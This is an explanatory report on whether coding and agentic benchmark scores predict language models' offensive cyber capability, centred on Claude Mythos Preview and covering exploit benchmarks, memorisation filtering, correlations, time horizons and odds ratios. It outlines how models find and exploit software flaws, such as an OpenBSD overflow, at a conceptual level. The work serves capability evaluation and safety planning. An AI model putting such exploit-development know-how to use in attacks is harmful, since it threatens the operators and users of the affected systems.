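# Do coding and agentic benchmark scores predict offensive cyber capability, and what does filtering memorised items change?

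## The benchmarks, the cyber tests and the claim that links them

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and automated programming tools, publish scores on standard tests with almost every new model. Many of these tests are coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks that software scores automatically. Others are agentic benchmarks, in which the model acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a desktop. Neither kind directly measures offensive cyber capability, the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems, exploit them and chain such steps into an attack. Direct tests of that ability exist, but many are new or private, so developers and commentators often use coding scores as a proxy. The proxy can mislead if coding skill and attacking skill don't rise together, or if the coding score is too high because the model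 saw some of the answers in training.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, said it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described a model that could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, received access for defensive work, as did more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended access to about 150 more organisations. The model's technical report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), attributes the restriction largely to the model's cyber skill, and a footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, did not require it. The same report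 lists scores on coding, terminal, browsing and exam-style tests, all higher than those of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic linked the two causally in its announcement, which calls the cyber capabilities "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for cyber work. They wrote that the capabilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the improvements that help the model patch a flaw also help it exploit one.

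Anthropic trained the model and is better placed than anyone to know this, but the only evidence in the announcement is that the same model also had the highest coding scores to date. A larger network or more training data could have improved both skills without either causing the other. A model "not explicitly trained" for these skills could also have seen examples of them, because Anthropic trained it partly on public internet text, where security researchers publish many worked exploits. According to the technical post, Opus 4.6, a strong coding model by the standards of early 2026, had a success rate near zero at developing exploits on its own. This counts against a simple version of the claim, since coding skill at that level was evidently not enough.

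### What the coding and agentic benchmarks ask

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known coding benchmark. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code without seeing the tests that decide its score. Some of those tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is resolved, while others check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

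One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the bug report, Django's username check accepts a name that ends in a line break. The gold patch, the original human-written fix that the benchmark uses as its reference solution, replaces one symbol in each of two text patterns with a stricter one. A model's patch can be different as long as the tests pass.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates for unfair tests and vague descriptions. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material faults that the review had missed in 59.4% of them. In one problem, from the code checker pylint, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that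 uses any other name fails. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026.

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale, keeps the SWE-bench format but uses harder problems. Anthropic describes them as coming from actively maintained projects and needing larger fixes that span several files. SWE-bench Multilingual extends the format to nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Multimodal extends it to reports that include screenshots.

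Terminal-Bench 2.0, from researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, tests models on 89 command-line tasks. Each task runs in its own isolated environment with fixed computing resources and a time limit, and the score is the average reward over repeated attempts. A model that generates text slowly gets fewer steps within the time limit, so the score partly measures server speed. When Anthropic applied the maintainers' latest corrections and allowed four hours per task, Mythos Preview's score rose by about ten points. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and limits during a test. OpenAI's published Terminal-Bench result came from a specialised harness.

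BrowseComp and OSWorld are less closely related to programming. In BrowseComp, the model uses search and page-reading tools to answer questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web. In OSWorld, it uses mouse and keyboard actions to do everyday jobs on a live Ubuntu desktop, such as editing a document or managing files. Anthropic allowed at most 100 actions per task and counted first-attempt successes.

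Developers usually report exam-style tests in the same table. These are sets of questions with short, fixed answers, such as the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond or the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In their basic form, they don't require the model to take any actions.

### What the cyber tests ask

Breaking into a system through a new flaw takes two steps. Vulnerability discovery is finding a weakness that nobody pointed out, and exploit development is turning a known weakness into a working means of unauthorised action. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, insists in its assessment *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the two be kept separate. A flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, shows why. The 16-year-old flaw lets a malicious video write a few bytes outside the memory set aside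 for it. Carlini and colleagues count it as a real discovery in heavily tested code, but they think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Cyber tests cover different parts of this path. The oldest common format is the capture-the-flag task, in which the organisers hide a secret string in a deliberately flawed target, and the model scores by breaking in and returning the string. Cybench is a public set of 40 such tasks from four competitions. Anthropic no longer considers it informative because Mythos Preview solved every challenge that the company ran. Cybench is now saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the attainable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates models.

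CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Each of its 1,507 tasks describes a flaw in an open-source program, and the model must trigger a crash through that flaw. The crash counts only if it does not also occur in the patched version. The benchmark does not test discovery, because the description points to the flaw, or exploit development, because crashing a program falls far short of controlling it. The task wording also makes the scores less reliable. Epoch AI notes that the instructions do not make clear that the model must use only the described flaw, and estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to work from.

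Two benchmarks from 2026, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, test whether a model can go from crashing a program to controlling it. A proof-of-concept shows that a bug is reachable but not that an attacker could do harm with it (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable build and the patch that fixes it, and programs check whether it achieves each of 16 successive capabilities, from triggering the bug to running arbitrary code. ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other software. The model gets the source code, a description and an input that already triggers the flaw. It must then run code on a remote target at a privilege level that should be out of reach, and retrieve a freshly generated secret.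 The baseline setting switches off several standard defences, so a success there is weaker evidence about hardened systems.

In Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, the model starts from 50 categories of crash in the browser's JavaScript engine. It has to choose a promising one, then build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory. Full code execution earns 1 point and a controlled crash earns 0.5. The test omits Firefox's process sandbox, which would confine such an exploit in ordinary use.

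Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test a whole attack sequence. The attacker must complete many linked steps across several machines, exploiting outdated software, configuration errors or reused passwords, to reach a defined goal such as stealing data. The UK government's AI Security Institute scores models on its ranges by the average number of steps they complete. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* places such simulations in a series of progressively harder tests that it has built since 2023.

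Vulnerability discovery has the least benchmark coverage. In June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Anthropic instead tests its models on real software. The harness gives the model a program and its source code in an isolated container, with a prompt that is essentially a request to find a security vulnerability. It runs separate copies of the model on the files most likely to contain one.

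### Which skills carry over

That harness also provides the best argument for a link with coding. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview inside Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool. In a typical attempt, the model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, adds debugging output and tries again. An attempt at a SWE-bench problem follows much the same loop. Reading a large codebase, debugging, working in a shell and persisting through many failed steps help with both tasks, and Terminal-Bench directly exercises shell work and persistence. BrowseComp and OSWorld share less with an attack, mainly persistence and perhaps gathering information about a target.

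The first difference is in the search. A SWE-bench task comes with a description of the symptom, while a bug hunter has no such report and must look for a state that the programmers believed impossible. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that could be triggered only if one number was both below one limit and above another. This cannot happen in normal traffic, but an attacker can cause it by sending a value about two billion away from the expected range. The computer's subtraction then overflows and both comparisons come out true, so the kernel writes to an invalid address and the machine crashes.

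SWE-bench Verified also does not test the exploitation of memory errors, because all its projects are in Python, which normally manages memory for the programmer. Most of the bugs in Anthropic's post are memory errors in C and C++. Coding tasks also stay inside one prepared environment, so they do not require moving between machines, and nobody is watching for an intruder.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) followed attacks from reconnaissance through delivery and exploitation to the attacker's final goal. They found that existing cyber evaluations often overlooked evasion, obfuscation and persistence (keeping a foothold after the break-in). The cyber ranges where outside testers tried Mythos Preview also lacked many of the defensive tools of a real network. A high correlation between coding and cyber scores would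 therefore be little evidence about stealth, because neither score measures it much.

### Contamination and memorisation

Contamination means that benchmark questions or answers are in a model's training data, or that the model can access them during the test. Memorisation is the narrower case where the model reproduces an answer from its training data instead of working it out. A model has not necessarily memorised a contaminated item. OpenAI compares contamination to students seeing an exam in advance, which helps them do better even if they have not memorised the answers.

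SWE-bench is highly vulnerable to memorisation because its problems and fixes are in public repositories that AI developers also use for training. In the pylint task, for example, a model that has memorised the original fix can use the function name `get_annotation`, while an equally able model that works out the fix itself has to guess the name, so memory could be mistaken for skill. Anthropic has tried to address this with a memorisation filter, which removes items suspected of being memorised and rescores the models on the rest.

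Cyber tests built on old vulnerabilities have the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues say this is largely why they turned to zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers, since a model cannot have read about a bug that nobody had reported. If both kinds of score depend on remembered public code, they may rise together for a reason that has little to do with skill.

### What it would mean to predict

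The claim that coding scores predict cyber capability can mean that the scores put models in the right order of cyber skill, that a gain in coding predicts the size of the gain in cyber skill, or that a coding score shows whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others. In an invented example, three successive models score 60, 70 and 80 on a coding benchmark and 2, 4 and 60 on an exploit test. The coding scores rank the models perfectly, but a straight line through the first two models forecasts an exploit score of 6 for the third, a tenth of its actual score. If the danger threshold is an exploit score of 50, the ranking does not show that the third model has passed it.

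If memorisation inflates every model's score equally, the ranking stays the same, but a model can pass a fixed cut-off it would otherwise have missed. Uneven inflation can reverse the ranking, and inflation that grows with each model generation makes progress in coding look faster than it is.

Safety decisions depend on whether a model reaches a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, finds that most developers' policies define dangerous levels of capability and compare test results with them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its members name cyber attack as a key risk, though thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think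 tank, says part of the difficulty is that benchmarks usually measure whether a model can perform a task, whereas a test for danger has to measure what that performance adds to the tools an attacker already has.

Anthropic based the Mythos Preview decision on what the model did to real operating systems and browsers, and coding scores did not settle it. In published safety frameworks, these scores serve mostly as an early warning. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists advanced software engineering among six general abilities it treats as precursors of dangerous capabilities, including offensive cyber operations. Microsoft runs benchmarks for these abilities at several stages of training and before deployment, and repeats them at least every six months. A model with frontier-level results then gets a deeper assessment with adversarial testing, and only that assessment determines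 its risk level. A miss is worse than a false alarm, which leads only to some extra testing, because a model with modest coding scores but unusual skill at cyberattacks might never reach the deeper assessment.

OpenAI's case is less direct. It says that tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, which is its counterpart to these policies. But it does not present SWE-bench as a measure of hacking.

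Microsoft also requires that the best models typically score below 70% on any benchmark it uses for the alarm. SWE-bench Verified would not meet this requirement, because three of the models in Anthropic's April table score above 80%. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful leading indicator for now and intends to replace them with more direct tests of the dangerous capabilities as those tests mature.

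## Correlations and trends across many models

Microsoft's early warning works only if models that do well on general tests also tend to do well on cyber tests. Researchers measure this with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. The Pearson coefficient uses the scores themselves, while the Spearman coefficient uses only the models' ranks, so it is less sensitive to scores that bunch up near the maximum.

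### The same models on SWE-bench and Cybench

The simplest check is to run the same models on a coding benchmark and a cyber benchmark with the same harness. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) did this with SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Each model had a Bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and was limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

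Their table gives SWE-bench Verified and Cybench scores for 16 models. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest of both, at 33% on SWE-bench Verified and 20% on Cybench. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.89, so a linear fit on the coding scores would account for nearly four-fifths of the variation in the Cybench scores.

The correlation between the coding score and Cybench is still about 0.89 after a linear adjustment for release date, so it isn't simply a result of newer models tending to be better at everything. It stays high because the sample mixes large and small models from the same months. General strength is a more serious rival explanation. Thirteen of the models also have a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A linear adjustment for that rating leaves a correlation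 of about 0.8, which suggests that the coding score carried some information about Cybench that the chat rating did not. These correlations are simple calculations from the published table.

Part of that information may reflect how well a model uses the harness. A model that can't use a shell properly fails both benchmarks, and one small Qwen model scored zero on each. A chat rating is only a rough measure of general capability, so adjusting for it doesn't fully remove its effect. The scores are also coarse, since each Cybench task is worth 2.5 points. GPT-4 Turbo and o1-mini, for example, were about one point apart on SWE-bench Verified, but one solved 5% of Cybench and the other 15%. All 16 models date from 2024 or earlier, and none solved more than a fifth of the cyber tasks, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

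A correlation across models doesn't show that teaching a model to program makes it a better attacker. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) has some evidence that such training doesn't help. It tested the SWE-agent-LM models, which were trained specifically for software engineering, on several sets of capture-the-flag tasks. The smaller version solved none of the tasks. The larger one scored below Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model of the same size, on every set. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the SWE-agent-LM models started from a different, programming-oriented version of Qwen2.5.

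Meta's Code World Model, which was built for programming, is a similar case. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it performed no better than other open models on security questions and capture-the-flag tasks, and sometimes worse. Both cases involve open models well below the frontier, and narrow training can damage skills a model already had. They are evidence that extra coding practice is not enough to improve cyber skills, but they don't rule out Anthropic's claim that broader improvements produced Mythos Preview's cyber skills.

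### The common factor

Scores on most benchmarks are correlated across models, regardless of what the benchmarks are meant to measure. In *Safetywashing*, an early study that included cyber knowledge, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put every test on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's general capability score.

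This score had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the cyber part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of hazardous knowledge. The paper prints the correlation as negative because its scale gives higher marks for knowing less. The correlation with the computing power used in training was almost the same. Two of the general tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, but a single test usually correlates more strongly with a composite than with another single test, because averaging cancels out some of the noise.

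The cyber test in that study measures what a model knows and does not require it to break into anything. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tests both knowledge and practical skill, using security quizzes, capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and contests in which models attack an opponent's machines while defending their own. It found that knowledge of cybersecurity "does not imply attack and defense abilities", and summarised the scores as 70–89% on knowledge and 20–50% on execution.

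An easy test and a hard test can produce very different averages and still rank models identically, so the gap between those two ranges isn't evidence that the skills are separate. The scores of individual models are more useful. Four models took both Cybench and CyberMetric, a large multiple-choice security quiz. Their quiz scores ranged from 87% to 89%, while their Cybench scores ranged from 10% to 31%. The model with the best score on SecEval, another quiz, got 78% to GPT-5's 70% but solved half as much of Cybench.

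CAIBench tested only four models, two of them developed by Alias Robotics, the company behind the study. The choice of harness also made a large difference in the attack-and-defence contests. The summary range for execution slightly understates performance, because models solved between 45% and 75% of the easiest capture-the-flag set. But the main finding is plausible, and it doesn't contradict the 0.86 correlation from Ren and colleagues. Their models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024, and scores on almost any two tests will correlate across so wide a range. The CAIBench models all did well on the quiz, so it could no longer separate them.

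Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives more recent figures for ordinary benchmarks, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. Cyber is not one of the types. Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of model release dates raises these correlations. METR's results, for instance, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Correlations can be lower between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

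Benchmark scores share a strong common factor, but its cause is unclear. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI applied the same kind of component analysis to a newer set of benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark, including SWE-bench Verified. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all Claude models.

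The essay offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds would produce nearly the same scores. The essay takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

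Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is a deep explanation of the correlation. If it is right, a coding score should remain a useful warning of cyber capability even when nobody is trying to build a hacking model. If the correlation is instead contingent, the warning could fail once a developer trained for cyber work, because the cyber score could then rise without the coding score rising.

### Forecasting a cyber score from general capability

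A common factor should make forecasts possible, and this was what Pimpale and colleagues actually set out to test. Their preferred method for agentic benchmarks has two steps. It first fits a straight line from release date to Chatbot Arena rating, using only the best models at each date:

rating = c × date + d

It then converts the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(e₁ × rating + f))

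Here c, d, e₁ and f are fitted parameters, and the curve keeps every predicted score between 0 and 1. The Cybench prediction uses no coding scores, so the method tests whether general progress forecasts cyber skill, not whether SWE-bench scores do.

Pimpale and colleagues checked six versions of the approach on 38 older models, each time fitting the earlier models and predicting the later ones. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points with the chat rating as the middle step, 8.2 points with a component-based capability score, and 12.5 points when predicting from the date alone. But the targets were six general tests, such as GPQA and a set of mathematics problems, and some of the test periods lasted only two months. These errors are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works for cyber tasks a year ahead.

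The method forecast scores of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench for January 2026, assuming harnesses as good as the best public ones. It forecast that SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 90% in about March 2026. The best guess for reaching 90% on Cybench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

Mythos Preview got full marks in Anthropic's Cybench run in April 2026, at the very edge of that interval and about eight months before the best guess. The forecasters had warned that they might be too conservative, because almost all their data came from models without long reasoning at test time. The forecast based on general capability was right that models would solve Cybench within a few years, but a developer who had scheduled its safeguards for December would have been late.

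### The Cyber-ECI and Mythos Preview

Single benchmarks make poor yardsticks over several years, because each one saturates. The Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many of them. Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks for the general version. Each model has one ability value, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a logistic curve connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (ability − difficulty)))

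Models can be compared even if they don't all have scores on the same benchmarks. If a few models have scores on both an old benchmark and a new one, those scores show how much harder the new one is. This puts models with scores on only one of the two on the same scale.

Epoch AI built the Cyber-ECI by applying a modified version of this method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks. They include Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym; capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges from the AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI; and SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's set of 405 smart contracts that attackers had already exploited. Most measure exploit development. Two don't really test attacking, since NL2Bash tests whether a model can write shell commands that match a description, and Microsoft's CTI-REALM tests whether it can write rules that detect intruders.

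Epoch AI had to make several judgement calls. Some benchmarks count only first attempts, while others count a success in any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts. Epoch AI read some scores off published charts and took others from developers' own reports. It also treated 65% as the maximum score on ExploitGym, because its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code at all. Any ceiling of 50% or more gives similar results.

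Mythos Preview reached its score on this index about 7 months earlier than if the trend since early 2025 had continued, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but both leads are measured against the same trend line, and uncertainty about that line widens both intervals.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. Many benchmarks in the early comparisons with GPT-5.5 were close to saturation, so they could hardly have shown a difference. The chart also has two points for Mythos Preview, one for an early internal version close to GPT-5.5 and one for the much stronger version that partners received in April. Correlating coding and cyber scores therefore requires both to come from the same version.

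Epoch AI's assessment puts Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of the cyber trend but doesn't give its lead on the general index, so we can't tell whether general benchmarks would have predicted the jump. They would have if the model was also about 7 months ahead on the general index, but if it was only a month or two ahead, the jump was largely specific to cyber. Epoch AI also publishes a software engineering version of the index. Comparing each model's score on that version with its Cyber-ECI score would test coding as a proxy for cyber capability more directly than anything in the assessment.

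Cyber skill may be partly separate from coding skill. *CyberGym* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, notes that SWE-bench problems often need only a local code change, while its own tasks require reasoning across a whole repository. That difference may be shrinking as coding benchmarks become harder.

### Time horizons in software and in cyber work

A time horizon expresses capability in hours of human work. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, run the model on all the tasks, and fit a curve for its chance of success:

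P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × (θ − β)))

β is the difficulty of the task, for which the method uses human completion time on a logarithmic scale. θ is the ability of the model, and a sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Where β equals θ the model succeeds half the time, and that task length is its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is always shorter.

METR developed this method for software tasks. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied it to five sets of cyber tasks, from one-line shell commands to competition puzzles that took the fastest human team 25 hours. He found that the cyber horizon doubled about every five months, compared with about seven in METR's software study at the time. But the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, a tenth of METR's figure for software.

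Peters, a software engineer who called the work a hobby project, acknowledged several weaknesses. Each model tried each task only once. He estimated most of the human times with help from an AI model, and for Cybench he used the time of the first team to solve each puzzle. Elite teams are fast, so these times make hard tasks look short and the horizon too low. In a follow-up, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), he added that all his longer tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles, which represent only a narrow part of real attacks.

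Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later repeated the exercise with ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, reached a 50% horizon of roughly three hours. Many of the human times are still estimates. Of 127 short shell tasks drawn from the Lyptus study, only 36 have real timings, according to *Think Fast* (2026).

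These two studies show how much the length of a measured horizon depends on method. At the growth rate Peters found, a horizon of six minutes in mid-2025 should have reached about 18 minutes roughly eight months later. Lyptus measured three hours, ten times as long. Most of that difference probably comes from differences in the human times, the tasks and the models' budgets. The tenfold gap Peters found between software and cyber may therefore be due more to elite puzzle solvers' times than to any special weakness of the models.

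Growth rates are easier to compare, since an error that multiplies every human completion time by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. AISI runs its own tasks, in which models must identify and exploit weaknesses. It timed experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also refits METR's software results from late 2024 onwards, which gives the closest match between cyber and software.

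| Estimate | Skill | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's data, fitted by AISI | Software | 80% | From late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | From late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | Cyber | 50% | From 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | Cyber | 50% | From 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Peters | Cyber | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | About 5 months |

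A doubling time of 4.2 months means sevenfold growth in a year, and 4.7 months means nearly sixfold. When AISI left out any one model, its cyber estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes the software figure. The gap between the two cyber estimates that start in 2019 is much larger than the gap between AISI's cyber estimate and the software one. As of November 2025, AISI had estimated the cyber doubling time at 8 months. At this level of precision, software and cyber horizons have grown at about the same rate since late 2024.

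Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded AISI's cyber trend. On METR's software tasks, adding Mythos Preview shortens the fitted doubling time from 4.2 to 4 months. One extra point at the end of a series rarely moves a fitted slope much, even when it is well above the line, so this small change is weak evidence that the jump was larger in cyber than in software.

The cyber measurement is also near its limit. AISI's set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI caps each model at 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a horizon. These tasks therefore can't measure how far above the trend the model is.

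### Why parallel trends do not predict a given model

Two skills can improve at the same rate without either predicting the other. Peters thought the similarity between software and cyber horizons was unsurprising, because larger models, better algorithms, more training from feedback and longer reasoning probably drive both. These causes raise the average of both skills from year to year. A safety team usually asks the narrower question of whether a new model that scores higher than expected on coding is likely to score higher than expected on cyber too.

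The two questions can have very different answers, as an invented example shows. Five successive models score 52, 58, 72, 78 and 90 on a coding benchmark and 10, 30, 38, 62 and 75 on a cyber benchmark. The correlation is 0.97, which looks like excellent evidence that coding scores are a good proxy for cyber capability.

Measuring what the coding score adds requires first removing the progress that release order alone predicts. The best-fit straight line rises by 9.6 points per model for the coding scores and by 16.2 for the cyber scores. The table gives each model's trend value and how far its actual score lies above or below it.

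| Model | Coding score | Coding trend | Difference | Cyber score | Cyber trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 50.8 | +1.2 | 10 | 10.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 58 | 60.4 | −2.4 | 30 | 26.8 | +3.2 |
| 3 | 72 | 70.0 | +2.0 | 38 | 43.0 | −5.0 |
| 4 | 78 | 79.6 | −1.6 | 62 | 59.2 | +2.8 |
| 5 | 90 | 89.2 | +0.8 | 75 | 75.4 | −0.4 |

The two differences have opposite signs in every row, and their correlation is about −0.93. Suppose a safety team knows both trends and sees that the third model scored 2 points above its coding trend. If the team therefore raises its cyber forecast above the 43 predicted by the cyber trend, the forecast becomes less accurate, because the true score is 38.

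The numbers in this example are deliberately extreme, and nobody has shown that real models behave this way. The example shows only that a raw correlation of 0.97 is compatible with a correlation of −0.93 once the trends are removed. Five models are also too few to establish a negative relationship, because even −0.93 misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after the trends are removed.

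Real frontier series are not much better. AISI cautions that it fits its trend to a small number of models, and each horizon estimate has a wide margin of error, so differences from the trend are mostly noise. A sample of many models released within a few months of each other is more informative, because there is less shared progress to remove. The 16 models that Pimpale and colleagues tested come closer to this, and their coding and cyber scores were still correlated after adjusting for release date. Repeating their comparison now would require harder tests than Cybench and SWE-bench Verified.

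## Comparisons between pairs of models

Comparing two models released close together requires little correction for the general progress that raises all scores over time. It also shows the size of a gain, which a correlation coefficient does not. But two models differ in many ways, and a new flagship usually beats its predecessor at almost everything, so a rise in both its coding and cyber scores is weak evidence that one predicts the other. It is more useful to check whether the coding gain would have predicted the size of the cyber gain, and to look for pairs in which only one of the two skills changed.

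### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing gains on different tests. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the failures, while a rise from 89% to 99% removes nearly all of them. The odds ratio deals with this better. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the odds ratio divides one model's odds by the other's:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

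On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of the problems and failed 6.1%, so its odds were about 15.4 to 1. Opus 4.6 solved 80.8%, which gives odds of 4.2 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore about 3.7.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4% | 82.0% | 16.6 | 2.4 |
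| BrowseComp | 83.7% | 86.9% | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| CyberGym, first reported | 66.6% | 83.1% | 16.5 | 2.5 |
| CyberGym, revised | about 74% | 83.1% | about 9 | 1.7 |
| ExploitGym | 1.7% | 17.5% | 15.8 | 12 |
| Firefox 147, any progress | 15.2% | 84.0% | 68.8 | 29 |

All the scores except those for ExploitGym are Anthropic's own. CyberGym has two rows because Anthropic later raised the Opus 4.6 score. The ExploitGym row comes from Cheng and colleagues, who gave each model two hours per task. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. Also counting break-ins through other flaws raises the totals to 226 and 36 and lowers the odds ratio to 8.

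In its launch announcement, Anthropic cited CyberGym as evidence of the "substantial difference" between the two models. With the revised score, CyberGym shows a smaller gain than either SWE-bench test or Terminal-Bench, and the large differences are in exploit development.

The odds ratios also allow a rough test of whether coding and cyber scores measure the same thing. In the logistic model behind the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of the odds ratio equals the benchmark's slope times the difference in ability, regardless of the benchmark's difficulty. If one ability determined the scores in every row and all the tests had similar slopes, the odds ratios would be about equal, but they range from 1.3 to 29. One ability could still explain that range, but only if the Firefox test's slope were about two and a half times that of SWE-bench Verified and nearly four times that of Terminal-Bench.

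A safety team that had seen only the four coding and agentic scores in April could have applied their median odds ratio of 2.7 to Opus 4.6's cyber results. It would have forecast nearly 89% on CyberGym (the actual score was 83%), about 33% on the Firefox test (84%) and 4% on ExploitGym (17%). All three scores rose, as forecast, but the forecast was slightly too high for CyberGym, which tests reproducing known flaws, and far too low for the two exploit tests.

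### What the Firefox score counts

According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview produced working exploits in 181 of Anthropic's 250 Firefox trials (72.4%) and achieved register control, meaning control over a value in the processor's working storage, in 29 more. Anthropic ran five trials for each crash category and awarded half a point for partial control. Press reports gave the results as 84% for Mythos Preview and 15.2% for Opus 4.6, and many readers will have taken these as the shares of trials that produced a working exploit. The 84% figure counts the 29 partial successes in full, giving 210 of 250 trials.

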